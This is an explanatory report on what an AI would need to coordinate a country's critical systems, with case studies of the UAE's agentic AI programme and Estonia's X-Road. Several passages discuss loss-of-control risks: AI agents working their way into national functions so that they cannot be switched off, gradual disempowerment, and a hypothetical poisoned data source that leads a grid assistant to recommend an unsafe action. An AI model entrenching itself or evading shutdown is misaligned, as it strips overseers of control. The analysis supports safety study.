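# Conditions under which an AI could coordinate a country's critical systems

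## What an AI would need in order to coordinate national systems

Critical national systems are those whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as electricity, water, transport, payments, health care and core government administration. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of 16 critical sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists them, including energy, water, financial services and government. CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* is a more detailed list of functions, such as "Distribute Electricity". CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines these as functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Failure therefore includes serious errors as well as outages,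 such as a benefits office's computers running all day but paying everyone the wrong amount.

Coordinating such systems means adjusting decisions in several of them to one another, whether by advice, instruction or direct action. People do this now. When electricity runs short on a cold evening, somebody has to decide which factories cut their use, whether the trains keep running and how long the hospitals can manage on generators, and each answer changes the others. No AI is known to have done this for a whole country, and existing uses are piecemeal. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, American operators use AI for anything from analytics dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, decision support from several AI systems together. About 80 percent of the owners and operators are private companies, so a government that wanted one AI to coordinate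 everything would have to involve many firms it does not run.

Researchers study AI coordination of national systems as a catastrophic risk because a country might no longer be able to switch off an AI that its power and banks relied on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects savvy agents to work their way into such functions. Governments are still attracted to the idea. The United Arab Emirates has announced AI agents across its federal government, and the motives that HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* gives for operators (efficiency, faster detection of trouble, competition) would also apply to ministries.

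### Advising, coordinating and controlling

An adviser recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, while a controller carries out its own decisions without asking anyone. A coordinator makes the decisions of several systems work together, either by advising or by controlling.

An ordinary home can have an adviser, a controller and a coordinator. The adviser is an app that shows when electricity will be cheap. The controller is the thermostat that turns on the boiler, and hardly anyone worries about it. The coordinator is software that times the car charger, washing machine and water heater so that together they don't blow the fuse.

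In the example of the cold evening, an AI acting as an adviser would warn the grid's control room that demand will exceed supply at six o'clock. As a coordinator, it would work out a joint plan in which the water company fills its reservoirs in the afternoon, the railway runs fewer trains and the hospitals stay connected. It would then send each body its part of the plan. As a controller, it would stop the pumps and open the switches itself.

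How widely an AI's influence reaches is separate from how much authority it has. A thermostat has full authority, but only over one boiler. If five ministries happened to follow an AI's advice, the AI would coordinate them even though it had no authority and a human signed every decision.

### The chain of conditions

For an AI to coordinate national systems, roughly the following has to hold:

1. The AI is competent at the task.
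2. It has data from many systems.
3. People in authority act on its advice.
4. The AI systems inside different bodies can work together.
5. The AI has authority to act, that is, the permission and technical access to carry out a decision without a person's approval.

If an AI fails to meet one of these requirements, meeting the others is usually useless, but there are two exceptions. A single AI that served every ministry would not need to cooperate with other AIs, and an AI would not need authority to act if officials carried out whatever it recommended.

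An AI would need to be competent to coordinate national systems, just as tax software is no use if it gets the sum wrong, however many people trust it. Competence is also the condition that has been measured most. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the most capable AI agents could complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, based on new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

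That week is the time a skilled person with little background, such as a new hire, would need for the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this measure for its earlier tests. Most of those tasks were software problems with answers that a program could check, and a senior official in a finance ministry does little work of that kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new tests that include more work requiring judgement, and the models did worse on that work. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

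How reliable the AI has to be matters at least as much as how long the task is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that for agents to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can be about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes long inside Google. All these figures come from AI research, and work in a benefits office might be easier or harder. An agent that fails half the time can still be good enough to draft memos, because someone reads them, but even an 80% success rate is poor for deciding which district loses power.

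A competent AI also needs information. A pharmacist who knows every drug interaction cannot warn a patient about a prescription stored in another clinic's computer. The two systems need interoperability, the ability to exchange data and use it correctly, which requires shared technical formats, legal permission and, though this is easily overlooked, shared meanings. If the tax office counts a couple as two people and the benefits office counts them as one household, an AI can receive both files intact and still add them up wrongly. Physical systems present further difficulties. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 226 sources about AI and critical infrastructure, and the recurring constraints it identifies include old equipment, an incomplete view of what the system is doing, and a mixture of data from office computers and industrial machinery.

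People also have to act on the AI's advice. Advice uptake is the degree to which people or institutions change their decisions because of an AI's recommendation. For example, a driver who leaves the motorway because a navigation app shows a jam ahead has taken its advice, and usually benefits. Following the same app past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence speaks against it. We could not distinguish the two by counting how often drivers obey the app, and a government that encourages officials to use good advice will probably also increase automation bias to some extent.

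Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure in an electricity control room. The company that runs the transmission grid has an AI assistant that advises operators but has no control over any system. It draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network's layout, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. This puts more stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair.

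The fourth condition concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps with software tools instead of only answering a question. Several agents that exchange messages or affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. For example, two friends' scheduling assistants form a small one when they arrange a lunch, and the friends may miss each other if the assistants interpret "next Friday" as different dates. Agents can also affect each other without communicating. If a grid company's agent lowers the price of electricity at noon, and a water company's agent runs its pumps whenever the price falls, the two affect each other through the grid.

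Faults can spread through such connections, and they can also appear in several places at once because different operators bought the same underlying model. It is hard to say how often this would happen. Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 of their sources to new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 to the spread of failures between systems. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades. Claims about how interacting AI systems would affect a country's infrastructure therefore rest largely on reasoning about mechanisms, with few observed cases to check them against.

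Authority to act lets an AI carry out a decision rather than only recommend it, as a direct debit takes a payment instead of reminding the account holder to make it. An override is a person's practical ability to reject, stop or reverse what an automated system does, such as the account holder's ability to cancel the debit in time. A right to cancel within half a second would not be practical, and Thapa and colleagues list decisions made faster than people can approve them among the ways operators lose control. The remedy they describe is "bounded deployment": narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, points at which a person must approve, and a way to roll back what the AI has done. These limits slow coordination, because an AI that must stay isolated and wait for approval in every ministry cannot quickly adjust the ministries' decisions to one another.

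### How the conditions multiply

Some invented numbers show how the chain works. Suppose that an AI has the data for 80% of the decisions in a government. Officials consult it on 60% of those. They follow its advice in 70% of the cases in which they consult it, and the administration carries out the result unchanged in 90% of the cases in which they follow it. Then the share of all decisions that the AI shapes is

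0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. None of the four numbers looks alarming or disappointing by itself, and together they leave the AI out of seven decisions in ten.

The multiplication is sound because each percentage is a share of what remained after the previous step. But the factors are not independent, so a change in one can change the others. If the advice turns out well, officials consult the AI more often, and agencies have a reason to connect more of their data. Officials who consult it often enough get out of practice at doing the work themselves, which leaves them less able to challenge a recommendation they doubt. Suppose consultation rises from 60% to 80% and agreement from 70% to 85%, with the other two numbers unchanged. The AI now shapes about 49% of decisions, though nobody has given it any new authority. A well-publicised blunder could lower both consultation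 and agreement within a week.

The 30% figure does not include competence as a factor, so a bad adviser can score as high as a good one. It also gives the same weight to a parking permit and a national budget, and it includes cases in which the official would have reached the same decision alone. If half of the 30% were such cases, the AI changed only about 15% of decisions, which is closer to what advice uptake means.

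To coordinate national systems, an AI would have to shape several decisions that belong to the same plan. Suppose a plan needs one decision from the energy ministry and one from the transport ministry, and the AI shapes 30% of the decisions in each. If its influence on one is independent of its influence on the other, it shapes both only about 9% of the time. But the two may well be related, because in an emergency both ministries might turn to the same AI in the same hour with the same data. It could then shape both decisions nearly 30% of the time. An average taken over quiet months would understate the AI's influence in an emergency.

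### Dependence

An institution depends on an AI when it can no longer do a task acceptably without it. Most people depend on their phones for telephone numbers in a milder way. The phone stores the numbers, so they have stopped memorizing them, and they don't notice until the battery dies. An AI can start coordinating before anyone depends on it. Dependence develops later and makes the arrangement hard to undo.

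Officials can refuse an AI's advice in practice only if they know what to do instead. In the example above, they needed that knowledge in the 30% of consultations in which they turned the advice down. Without it, they would still have a formal right to refuse but be unable to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation in this position can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch, yet find the switch increasingly hard to use because turning the system off would disrupt too much. It connects this to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their institutions little by little, without any single takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that human control comes in degrees, and that people can lose some of it without any AI gaining it. For example, people's decision-making skills may fade after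 long use of AI.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to running the American grid and communications networks, while AI itself depends on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. After a large blackout, engineers might need an AI to restore power when the AI itself has no power. The paper also compares AI adoption to the 1990s, when utilities gradually began connecting their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The consequences of failure differ by sector. A model failure at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

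None of this makes dependence inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* names three things that limit the harm from an interruption: fallback systems that work independently of the AI, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for the changeover. All three cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Pendleton and colleagues want such measures in place now, before operators integrate AI so deeply into their systems that reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive.

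## The United Arab Emirates: AI agents across the federal government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own government, under a federal Cabinet. In 2026 the Cabinet set out to deploy AI agents across the federal ministries. Its plans deal with four of the five conditions: data, advice, cooperation between systems and authority to act. It has published least about the fifth, competence. Almost everything known about the programme comes from government media offices, the state news agency WAM, or newspapers covering official launches. These sources are good evidence of what the government intends and has ordered, but much weaker evidence that the software works.

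### From a target to a platform

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the programme in April 2026. Half of the government's sectors, services and operations were to use AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, by April 2028, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. During that period, the government would assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on how well and how quickly they adopted the technology, their understanding of it and their skill with AI tools.

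Two policies from the same Cabinet meeting cover data. One directs public bodies to collect data once and share it securely, as Estonia has long done. The other makes digital records the official source of core data, which solves part of the problem of shared meanings. An official record can establish whether a couple is married, but offices may still define a household differently in their rules.

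The government set the date before it had worked out how ministries should govern the agents, although the country already had a set of AI ethics principles. The prime minister's instructions in WAM's *بتوجيهات رئيس الدولة وكأول حكومة عالمياً/محمد بن راشد يعلن عن منظومة جديدة* include developing governance frameworks for AI in government bodies and give staff a new role as supervisors of intelligent systems.

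In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also launched training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners. Each ministry had to form a team under its own minister to set targets and choose indicators of progress, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

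The meaning of "half" depends on the indicator. A hypothetical ministry might have ten services, one handling 91,000 applications a year and the other nine handling 1,000 each. Handing five of the small services to AI agents would convert 50% of its services but 5% of its applications, while handing over only the large one would convert 10% of its services and 91% of its applications. The announcements do not specify how to count. Their wording has also softened, at least in English, from a promise of autonomous decision-making in the April text to models "supported by" agentic AI in the November strategy.

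In September, ministers approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, and an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions. Two weeks later, the emirate of Abu Dhabi's separate executive council used an agentic AI platform in a meeting. AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes" at the meeting, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The council approved a wider liveability strategy and a nurseries project, but it is unknown whether the tools changed either decision.

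By 13 October, a council of federal ministers was discussing how to connect ministries to a common platform called FedAI, WAM (2026) reported. The Cabinet approved the platform's launch on 25 November, along with its first strategy for agentic AI. Federal bodies are to develop and run their agents on FedAI, which they enter through a single access point, the National AI Gateway, according to WAM (2026). WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء* adds that government bodies can use the gateway to look up approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and the requirements for connecting them. The gateway therefore seems intended more for obtaining approved, compatible products than for central control.

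Two days earlier, ministers had demonstrated the most visible part of the programme, an agent called Mira that people will use to deal with the government by typing or speaking in ordinary words. In one demonstration, it checked a family's passports, found the expired ones, submitted the renewals and gave the application numbers, according to Gulf News' *Meet Mira*. Mira is due to open to the public in March 2027, and officials promise to have all government services on it before the end of that year. The Cabinet has ordered every federal body to connect its services to Mira by deadlines that the Cabinet approves.

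### A proposal's path through the Cabinet

Suppose transport officials want to keep heavy lorries off the motorways during the morning rush. They write a proposal and send it to the Cabinet. They may well use AI to draft it, but the government's description of the Cabinet AI Advisor starts with subjects that have already come before the Cabinet.

The 32 AI advisers then assess the proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects. They compare it with good practice abroad and with national priorities, using "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system will also link new subjects to past Cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). In the lorry case, one adviser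 might estimate the cost to haulage firms while another finds an old decision to speed up deliveries from the ports. Sami Abdelnour, an AI specialist quoted in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), expects the system to save time by running such analyses simultaneously, rather than having a file pass from one team to the next.

Whoever approves the sources has a lot of influence. If the approved sources cover haulage costs but leave out road deaths, all 32 advisers could undervalue the ban, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The announcements do not identify who approves the sources or how a ministry could request another source.

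The system presents a final recommendation on each subject. The advisers will sometimes disagree, since a ban that is good for air quality may be bad for shops. The government has not explained how the system turns 32 analyses into one recommendation, or whether ministers also see the disagreements. A minister who saw only "Approve, but exempt food deliveries" would not know, for example, that the economic analysis came out narrowly against the ban.

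The official texts describe the system as support for decision-making and have it give recommendations to ministers, which suggests that the ministers decide. But the clearest statements that people keep the final decision come from experts. Abdelnour says that people remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing the political and ethical questions and answering for the result. Members of a national experts programme, quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون*, agree that the system does not replace human decisions, and one wants it to come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. The experts may be right about how the Cabinet works today, but the announcements contain no rule that a person must approve each decision and no procedure for a minister who wants to reject a recommendation.

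If the ministers agree to the lorry ban, their decision goes to the second system, which is for issuing Cabinet decisions. It is meant to keep work going without interruption and speed up decisions. The official description, a system "within a governed framework", fits software with almost no authority to act, which would only draft the text, check it against existing law and send it round for signature. It also fits software with a great deal of authority, which would issue routine decisions under a general permission without a minister looking at each one.

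The Cabinet AI Advisor then follows up on the decision around the clock. If nobody had put up road signs a month after the ban, it could presumably alert the minister. It is unclear whether it could also write to the roads authority, set a deadline or change anything itself. Mohammed Al Ketbi, another member of the experts programme, expects government AI to help carry out decisions as well as help leaders make them.

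Even without any of those powers, the Advisor could coordinate ministries. Yasser Al Shehhi, also from the experts programme, says one of its main capabilities is linking effects across sectors, such as those of a transport policy on the economy, infrastructure and the environment. The Advisor would apply the same analyses and approved sources to every subject, so it would coordinate the ministries if ministers accepted its results often enough.

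### Incentives, a shared platform and central orders

Ministers know that the government will judge them partly on how fast they adopt AI. That should increase adoption, but a ministry can adopt AI without acting on its advice. It can install an agent, count the service as converted and let its staff work as before.

A ministry can also adopt agents too eagerly. Two ministers might each test an agent for licence applications and find that it wrongly rejects one application in twenty. One introduces it anyway and meets her target early, while the other spends six months fixing it. Under the April criteria, the first minister would score higher on speed, and the second would benefit only if the assessors credited him with understanding the technology better. A minister who wanted to look good would therefore have a reason to play down the agent's mistakes, as would the officials reporting to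 that minister.

The April plan does provide for continuous assessment of performance and impact before any wider rollout, and the November strategy has a target for the quality of the government's work. The government has not published how much weight these carry relative to speed. The minister also heads the team that chooses the targets and indicators used to judge the ministry. A central committee may review those choices, but the announcements do not describe such a review.

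Lower-ranking officials may find it easier to accept a recommendation and cite the system as justification than to reject it and explain the delay. This mechanism is plausible but has not been drawn from observation of UAE offices, and experiments on how officials treat algorithmic advice are better evidence. The training of 80,000 employees could weaken automation bias if it teaches them to spot errors, or strengthen it if it mainly teaches them to use the tools.

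Nine technology companies have joined the training programme, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Seven of them, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and the Emirati firm Presight, are also among FedAI's first 17 partners. They know the technology well, but they have little commercial reason to teach officials when not to use it.

FedAI helps mainly with interoperability. It lets government bodies share what they build, so if the education ministry develops an agent that reads foreign degree certificates, the labour ministry could use it for work permits. The platform is also meant to ensure that approved products are compatible. But compatible agents may not cooperate, for example if one tries to issue permits faster while another tries to check applicants more thoroughly. The announcements do not describe how agents from different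 ministries would exchange messages (a task for connecting protocols) or who would settle a conflict between their goals.

Mira avoids part of this difficulty because one agent deals with several bodies on the user's behalf. According to the official guide, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), Mira finds the right service, completes the steps, coordinates with the departments concerned and follows the request to the end. This coordination is small in scale and centres on one person's application. For example, a parent who registers a newborn may need documents from several offices, and Mira would put the steps in the right order. Nobody has announced that it will set priorities between the offices.

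With 17 partners, the ministries should be able to choose between suppliers, which makes it less likely that one faulty model affects all of them at once. But if a gateway that every ministry uses failed or an attacker got in, all of them could be affected. The Cabinet seems aware of this danger, since it launched FedAI on the same day it approved a framework for managing cyber crises and a "zero trust" policy, under which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. The government wants at least 90% of its agentic AI models and systems to run within secure government infrastructure, and FedAI can host open models, which anyone can download and run. Both steps should make it harder for a foreign supplier to cut the government off.

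Central authority makes all this quicker because the Cabinet can order federal bodies to connect to Mira, and an order can quickly settle whether they have legal permission. Federal bodies would still have to clean up old databases. An order also makes it harder for a ministry to hold back a service it considers unready, unless the Cabinet's timetable allows for delays.

The orders also have a limited reach. FedAI serves federal bodies, while the emirates run their own programmes. One in Dubai covers 33 of its government entities and more than 300 possible uses of AI in public services, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). The federal services announced so far mostly involve permits, identity documents, education, health appointments and business paperwork. No federal announcement gives an AI agent control of power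 stations, water plants or the payment network. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a federal committee to regulate electricity and water, but a minister chairs it and the report of the meeting mentions no role for AI.

Authority to act is hardest to judge for Mira. The guide leaves decisions and approval with the user, and Mira will not make payments without the user's prior consent. But Mohammed bin Taliah, the chief of government services, says in Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) that Mira will apply on people's behalf "proactively". Both descriptions can be true if Mira prepares an application and then waits for the user's approval.

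But the applicant's consent only settles whether to apply. An official or another agent must still decide whether to grant the permit. According to the guide, some procedures may need the government body to intervene, but it does not list them. If an official grants the permit, Mira only makes applying more efficient, but if another agent grants it, the state has handed over part of its authority, and the applicant's consent does nothing to check that decision.

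If Mira succeeds, people could come to depend on it. They can keep using the existing channels for any service that Mira does not yet offer, but it is uncertain whether those channels will stay open once Mira offers the same services. Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for government services, but the official accounts in English do not. If "exclusive" means that the older websites and counters will close, an outage at Mira would leave people with no other way to renew a residence permit, and former counter staff would gradually forget how to do the work.

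### Targets and results

The programme has produced many targets and few results so far. By late November 2026 the position was roughly as follows.

| Target | Deadline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in 50% of sectors, services and operations | April 2028 | No percentage |
| Training for 80,000 federal employees | None given | No number of people trained |
| Mira open to the public | March 2027 | Demonstrations by ministers |
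| All government services on Mira | End of 2027 | Too early |
| At least 50% less time for government operations and for developing strategies | None given | One ministry's claim of hours saved |
| Quality and accuracy of government outputs up by 90% | None given | No figure |

Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry and advanced technology, said that AI had saved his department about 14,600 staff hours a year, The National reported. At 1,800 working hours per person, that equals about eight full-time employees. The saving is believable for one department, but the report does not explain how the department measured it or whether it subtracted the time spent correcting the AI.

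The accuracy target is difficult to interpret. If an office now gets 95 decisions in 100 right, it cannot raise that number by 90%, because it would need to get about 180 in 100 right. The strategy may mean that errors should fall by 90%, which in this office would be from five in 100 to one in 200. The office could only prove that improvement if it had counted its errors before the agents arrived, and no such figures have been published.

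The government's announcements report that its digital services handled 308 million transactions in the past year, with 92% customer satisfaction for priority services. These figures suggest that the UAE is starting from a strong position, since agents can work much more easily with digital services than with paper records. But the figures do not concern the agents, so they cannot show whether agents improve the services.

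The government had planned to review its bodies' progress with agentic AI at its annual meetings on 8 to 10 November, according to Emarat Al Youm's *محمد بن راشد* (2026). The announcements in the following weeks repeated the 50% target but gave no figure for the ministries' progress towards it. There is no known independent evaluation of the programme, and no known published error rate for Mira or the Cabinet AI Advisor.

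It is also unknown how often ministers reject the Advisor's recommendations. That number would be useful only alongside an error rate, because a low rejection rate could reflect either good advice or automation bias. Suppose ministers reject three recommendations in 100. This may be sensible if the Advisor is almost always right, but if ten in 100 are wrong, ministers accept at least seven wrong ones.

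People affected by an agent's decision would need a way to appeal it. A worker whose residence permit an agent wrongly refused might be able to complain through the ordinary channels, but the announcements describe no appeal route for agents' decisions and no right to have a person review the case. Mira, which is supposed to follow an application until it is done, would help such a worker learn of the refusal quickly but would not help reverse it.

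### Albania's Diella and the American USAi

Albania has given an AI a grander title than any in the UAE. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's services portal, as a minister for public procurement. He promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. Diella therefore had a minister's title but not a minister's independent legal position, and a company that lost a tender would still have had to find a human or institution to hold responsible.

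USAi, which the US General Services Administration launched in August 2025, is much closer to FedAI. Federal agencies can use it to try out AI models from several companies for tasks such as answering questions, writing code and summarising documents. At launch, it gave the models no legal power to grant a benefit or sign a contract, and agencies could choose whether to use it. The UAE's Cabinet has ordered federal bodies to connect to Mira and grades ministers on how quickly they adopt AI, so similar tools could spread through its ministries faster, whether or not the tools were ready.

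## Estonia's X-Road: how separate state databases exchange data

When the UAE's Cabinet told public bodies to collect data once and share it, it adopted a practice that Estonia has developed over 25 years. Public bodies in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, have exchanged data through a network called X-Road since 2001. X-Road is software that lets one organisation's computer request data from another's and keeps a record of the exchange that either side can use as evidence. It is not an AI or a national database. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which Estonia and Finland founded in 2017, now develops it.

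X-Road makes it practical for the state to collect data only once. Estonia's digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, says in Swissinfo's *Estonia's Digital Affairs Minister* that when a child is born, the parents receive child benefits and the child gets a family doctor without the parents having to file several applications. An AI that coordinated state bodies would need much the same data.

### One question and its answer

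For example, a city's benefits office might need an applicant's income from the tax board. An official signs in to the office's own software, which checks who she is and passes her request to the office's security server, the computer that handles its X-Road traffic. The security server signs the request with the office's digital key, so the office cannot later deny having made it, and sends it over an encrypted connection directly to the tax board's security server.

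That server checks the office's certificate and whether the tax board has allowed the office to use this service. If so, the server forwards the question to the tax board's own system, and the answer comes back by the same route with the tax board's signature. NIIS's *X-Road Architecture* (2015) describes the exchange as direct, so the applicant's income never passes through a central database.

Both servers normally keep signed copies of the messages. An outside authority time-stamps new messages once a minute by default, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. If the applicant goes to court a year later, the office can prove what it asked, what the tax board answered and roughly when.

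Database owners that join X-Road still decide which other members may use which of their services, as NIIS's *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019) explains. X-Road checks which organisation is making a request, but each organisation is responsible for checking its own staff. When a city's benefits office requests data from the tax board, for example, the tax board knows which office is asking but relies on that office to have checked that the official is allowed to ask.

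A central X-Road server distributes the list of members and of the authorities that everyone trusts. The security servers keep copies, so they can work without the central server for a while, but they refuse incoming requests once the copies expire. They also need fresh proof that certificates are still valid, and without it they eventually stop communicating. NIIS designed the network to have no single point of failure, but this holds only for outages of limited length.

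### One application, four registers

Kadri, an invented applicant, has lost some of her working hours and asks her city for help with the rent. She fills in little more than her name and her rent. The benefits office checks the population register for who lives at her address, the tax board's data for what she earns, the unemployment fund's data for any payments to her, and the land register for whether she owns another home. Each query needs its own permission and leaves its own record.

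Some queries need only a yes or no. Tallinn's public transport is free for residents, and the operator checks that a cardholder still lives in the city without learning the address, according to The Irish Times' *'Will you e-marry me?'* (2026). The land register could also return just a yes or no, so the office would never see what Kadri owned or where. She can look up which organisations have accessed her data and ask for an explanation.

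If the tax board's system is down, the other three answers still arrive, but the office cannot finish the case. An office with its own copy of the tax data could finish it, though perhaps with last month's income figures.

### When correct data lead to a wrong decision

The European Commission's 2017 interoperability framework divides the work of connecting public bodies into four layers: legal, organisational, semantic and technical. For Kadri's application, the legal layer is the law that lets a city see her tax data for this purpose. The organisational layer includes how quickly the tax board must answer and who corrects a mistake. The semantic layer is agreement on what the data means, and the technical layer is shared formats and connections.

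X-Road supplies much of the technical layer. It does not convert data, so the city's software has to interpret whatever the tax board sends.

Kadri earns €700 a month and shares a flat with her brother, who earns €1,500. They split the rent and otherwise keep their money apart. The city helps households with less than €900 a month per person. The population register correctly reports two people at the address, and the office's software works out

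(€700 + €1,500) ÷ 2 = €1,100

and refuses her. But the benefit rules count people as one household only if they share their finances. By that definition Kadri is a household of one with €700, and she qualifies. Every signature is valid and every register has told the truth, yet the decision is wrong.

"Income" can cause the same trouble. One office may use it to mean pay before tax and another pay after tax. A yearly total is also a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular month, a problem at the centre of Australia's Robodebt scheme. A clerk might notice the shared surname and ask Kadri about her brother. An AI could ask too, but only if it knew that the two definitions differed, which a field that reads "household size: 2" doesn't show.

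Estonia requires state agencies to enter their information systems in a national catalogue, which also covers data models and the meanings of terms. A programmer can use it to look up what another agency's field means. However, the catalogue cannot resolve a conflict between two laws, so someone may have to change one of them or build a new service that requests the right information. Poor data quality is another obstacle. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that a third of the organisations surveyed were not actively improving their data quality.

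### What an AI agent could do on the network

An AI agent in the benefits office would send its questions through the office's security server and have the office's permissions. It could ask the four questions for Kadri's application in seconds and those for 5,000 other applicants overnight. It could not read police files if the police had given the office no access, and it could not search the tax board's records at will, because the board offers only certain services. Those services would also determine whether the agent could change a record. If one of them accepted new addresses from the office, the agent could submit them as easily as an official could.

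Even when the office has permission to use each service, an agent could combine the answers to many small queries into a profile of Kadri that no single register holds. The law has to prevent this, and Estonian law partly does. The once-only principle and data protection law together rule out a central hub for mass queries, according to the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's *Report on auditing discrimination and bias within Estonian public sector ADM systems* (2026). Experts interviewed for the report complained that the difficulty of using several institutions' data holds back automated decisions, but that difficulty also helps guard against an AI with too much reach.

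Investigators could later use the logs to establish that the agent had requested 5,000 people's incomes between midnight and 2 a.m., but not why it had requested them or how it had weighed them, so the office would also have to keep the agent's own records. The logs can also have gaps, because an organisation can switch off the recording of message contents or install its server without the message log. Where a service runs on several security servers, an administrator has to collect and combine the entries by hand, according to NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained*.

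X-Road's operator can block one member, or one of a member's subsystems, without disturbing the rest. If the city registered its agent as a separate subsystem, the operator could cut off the agent and leave the officials connected. That would immediately stop the agent from sending new questions but would not reverse decisions already made.

Estonia already makes modest use of AI on combined data. The Unemployment Insurance Fund's OTT system uses the fund's own records and other registers to predict how likely someone is to find work. A counsellor sees the prediction and makes the decision. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner reports that some comparisons have found OTT more precise than the counsellors. Clients do not see the prediction, and there is no procedure for telling them that an AI contributed to a decision about them.

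When an agent acts for a citizen, the state must also know whom it represents and what it may do. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on this from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* distinguishes between reading information, performing an action and obtaining a person's approval or signature, and permission for one should not imply permission for another. For example, an agent allowed to read a citizen's tax record could not then file her tax return.

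The government also wants to give AI agents identity codes so they can act "within clearly defined limits" (Estonian Government, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). The resulting bill would at first let each private individual register one agent. It met strong opposition, and no ministry had approved it by the deadline, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as a person with an ID card. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, answered that registration would be voluntary and that changing the law first would prevent delays later.

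Cybernetica has the stronger argument on security. The register entry for Kadri's agent does not show that the software now requesting her tax record is that agent.

### What became of Bürokratt

Estonia had hoped to give people a single assistant for using all these systems. Its vision paper for Bürokratt, published in February 2020, proposed a network of AI applications through which people could use public services, including by voice. The plan was to cover about 3,000 government services and possibly private ones, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU portal. Computer Weekly reported that Bürokratt might fill in a mortgage application at a bank with the user's consent.

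The legal limits on pooling data shaped Bürokratt's design. Each institution has its own chatbot and is responsible for that chatbot's content. Bürokratt directs each question to the right one. The chatbots drew mainly on public material such as the institution's website and legal documents. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner found that they answered general questions and made no automated decisions. A parent could learn how to apply for a nursery place, but the chatbot would not compare the family's records and apply on their behalf.

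The official target for Bürokratt was a voice and text assistant for online public services by the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem*. This project and a second one shared €53 million from the EU. The National Audit Office of Estonia reported that by May 2025 the country had spent more than €6 million on developing Bürokratt, and ten public organisations were using it.

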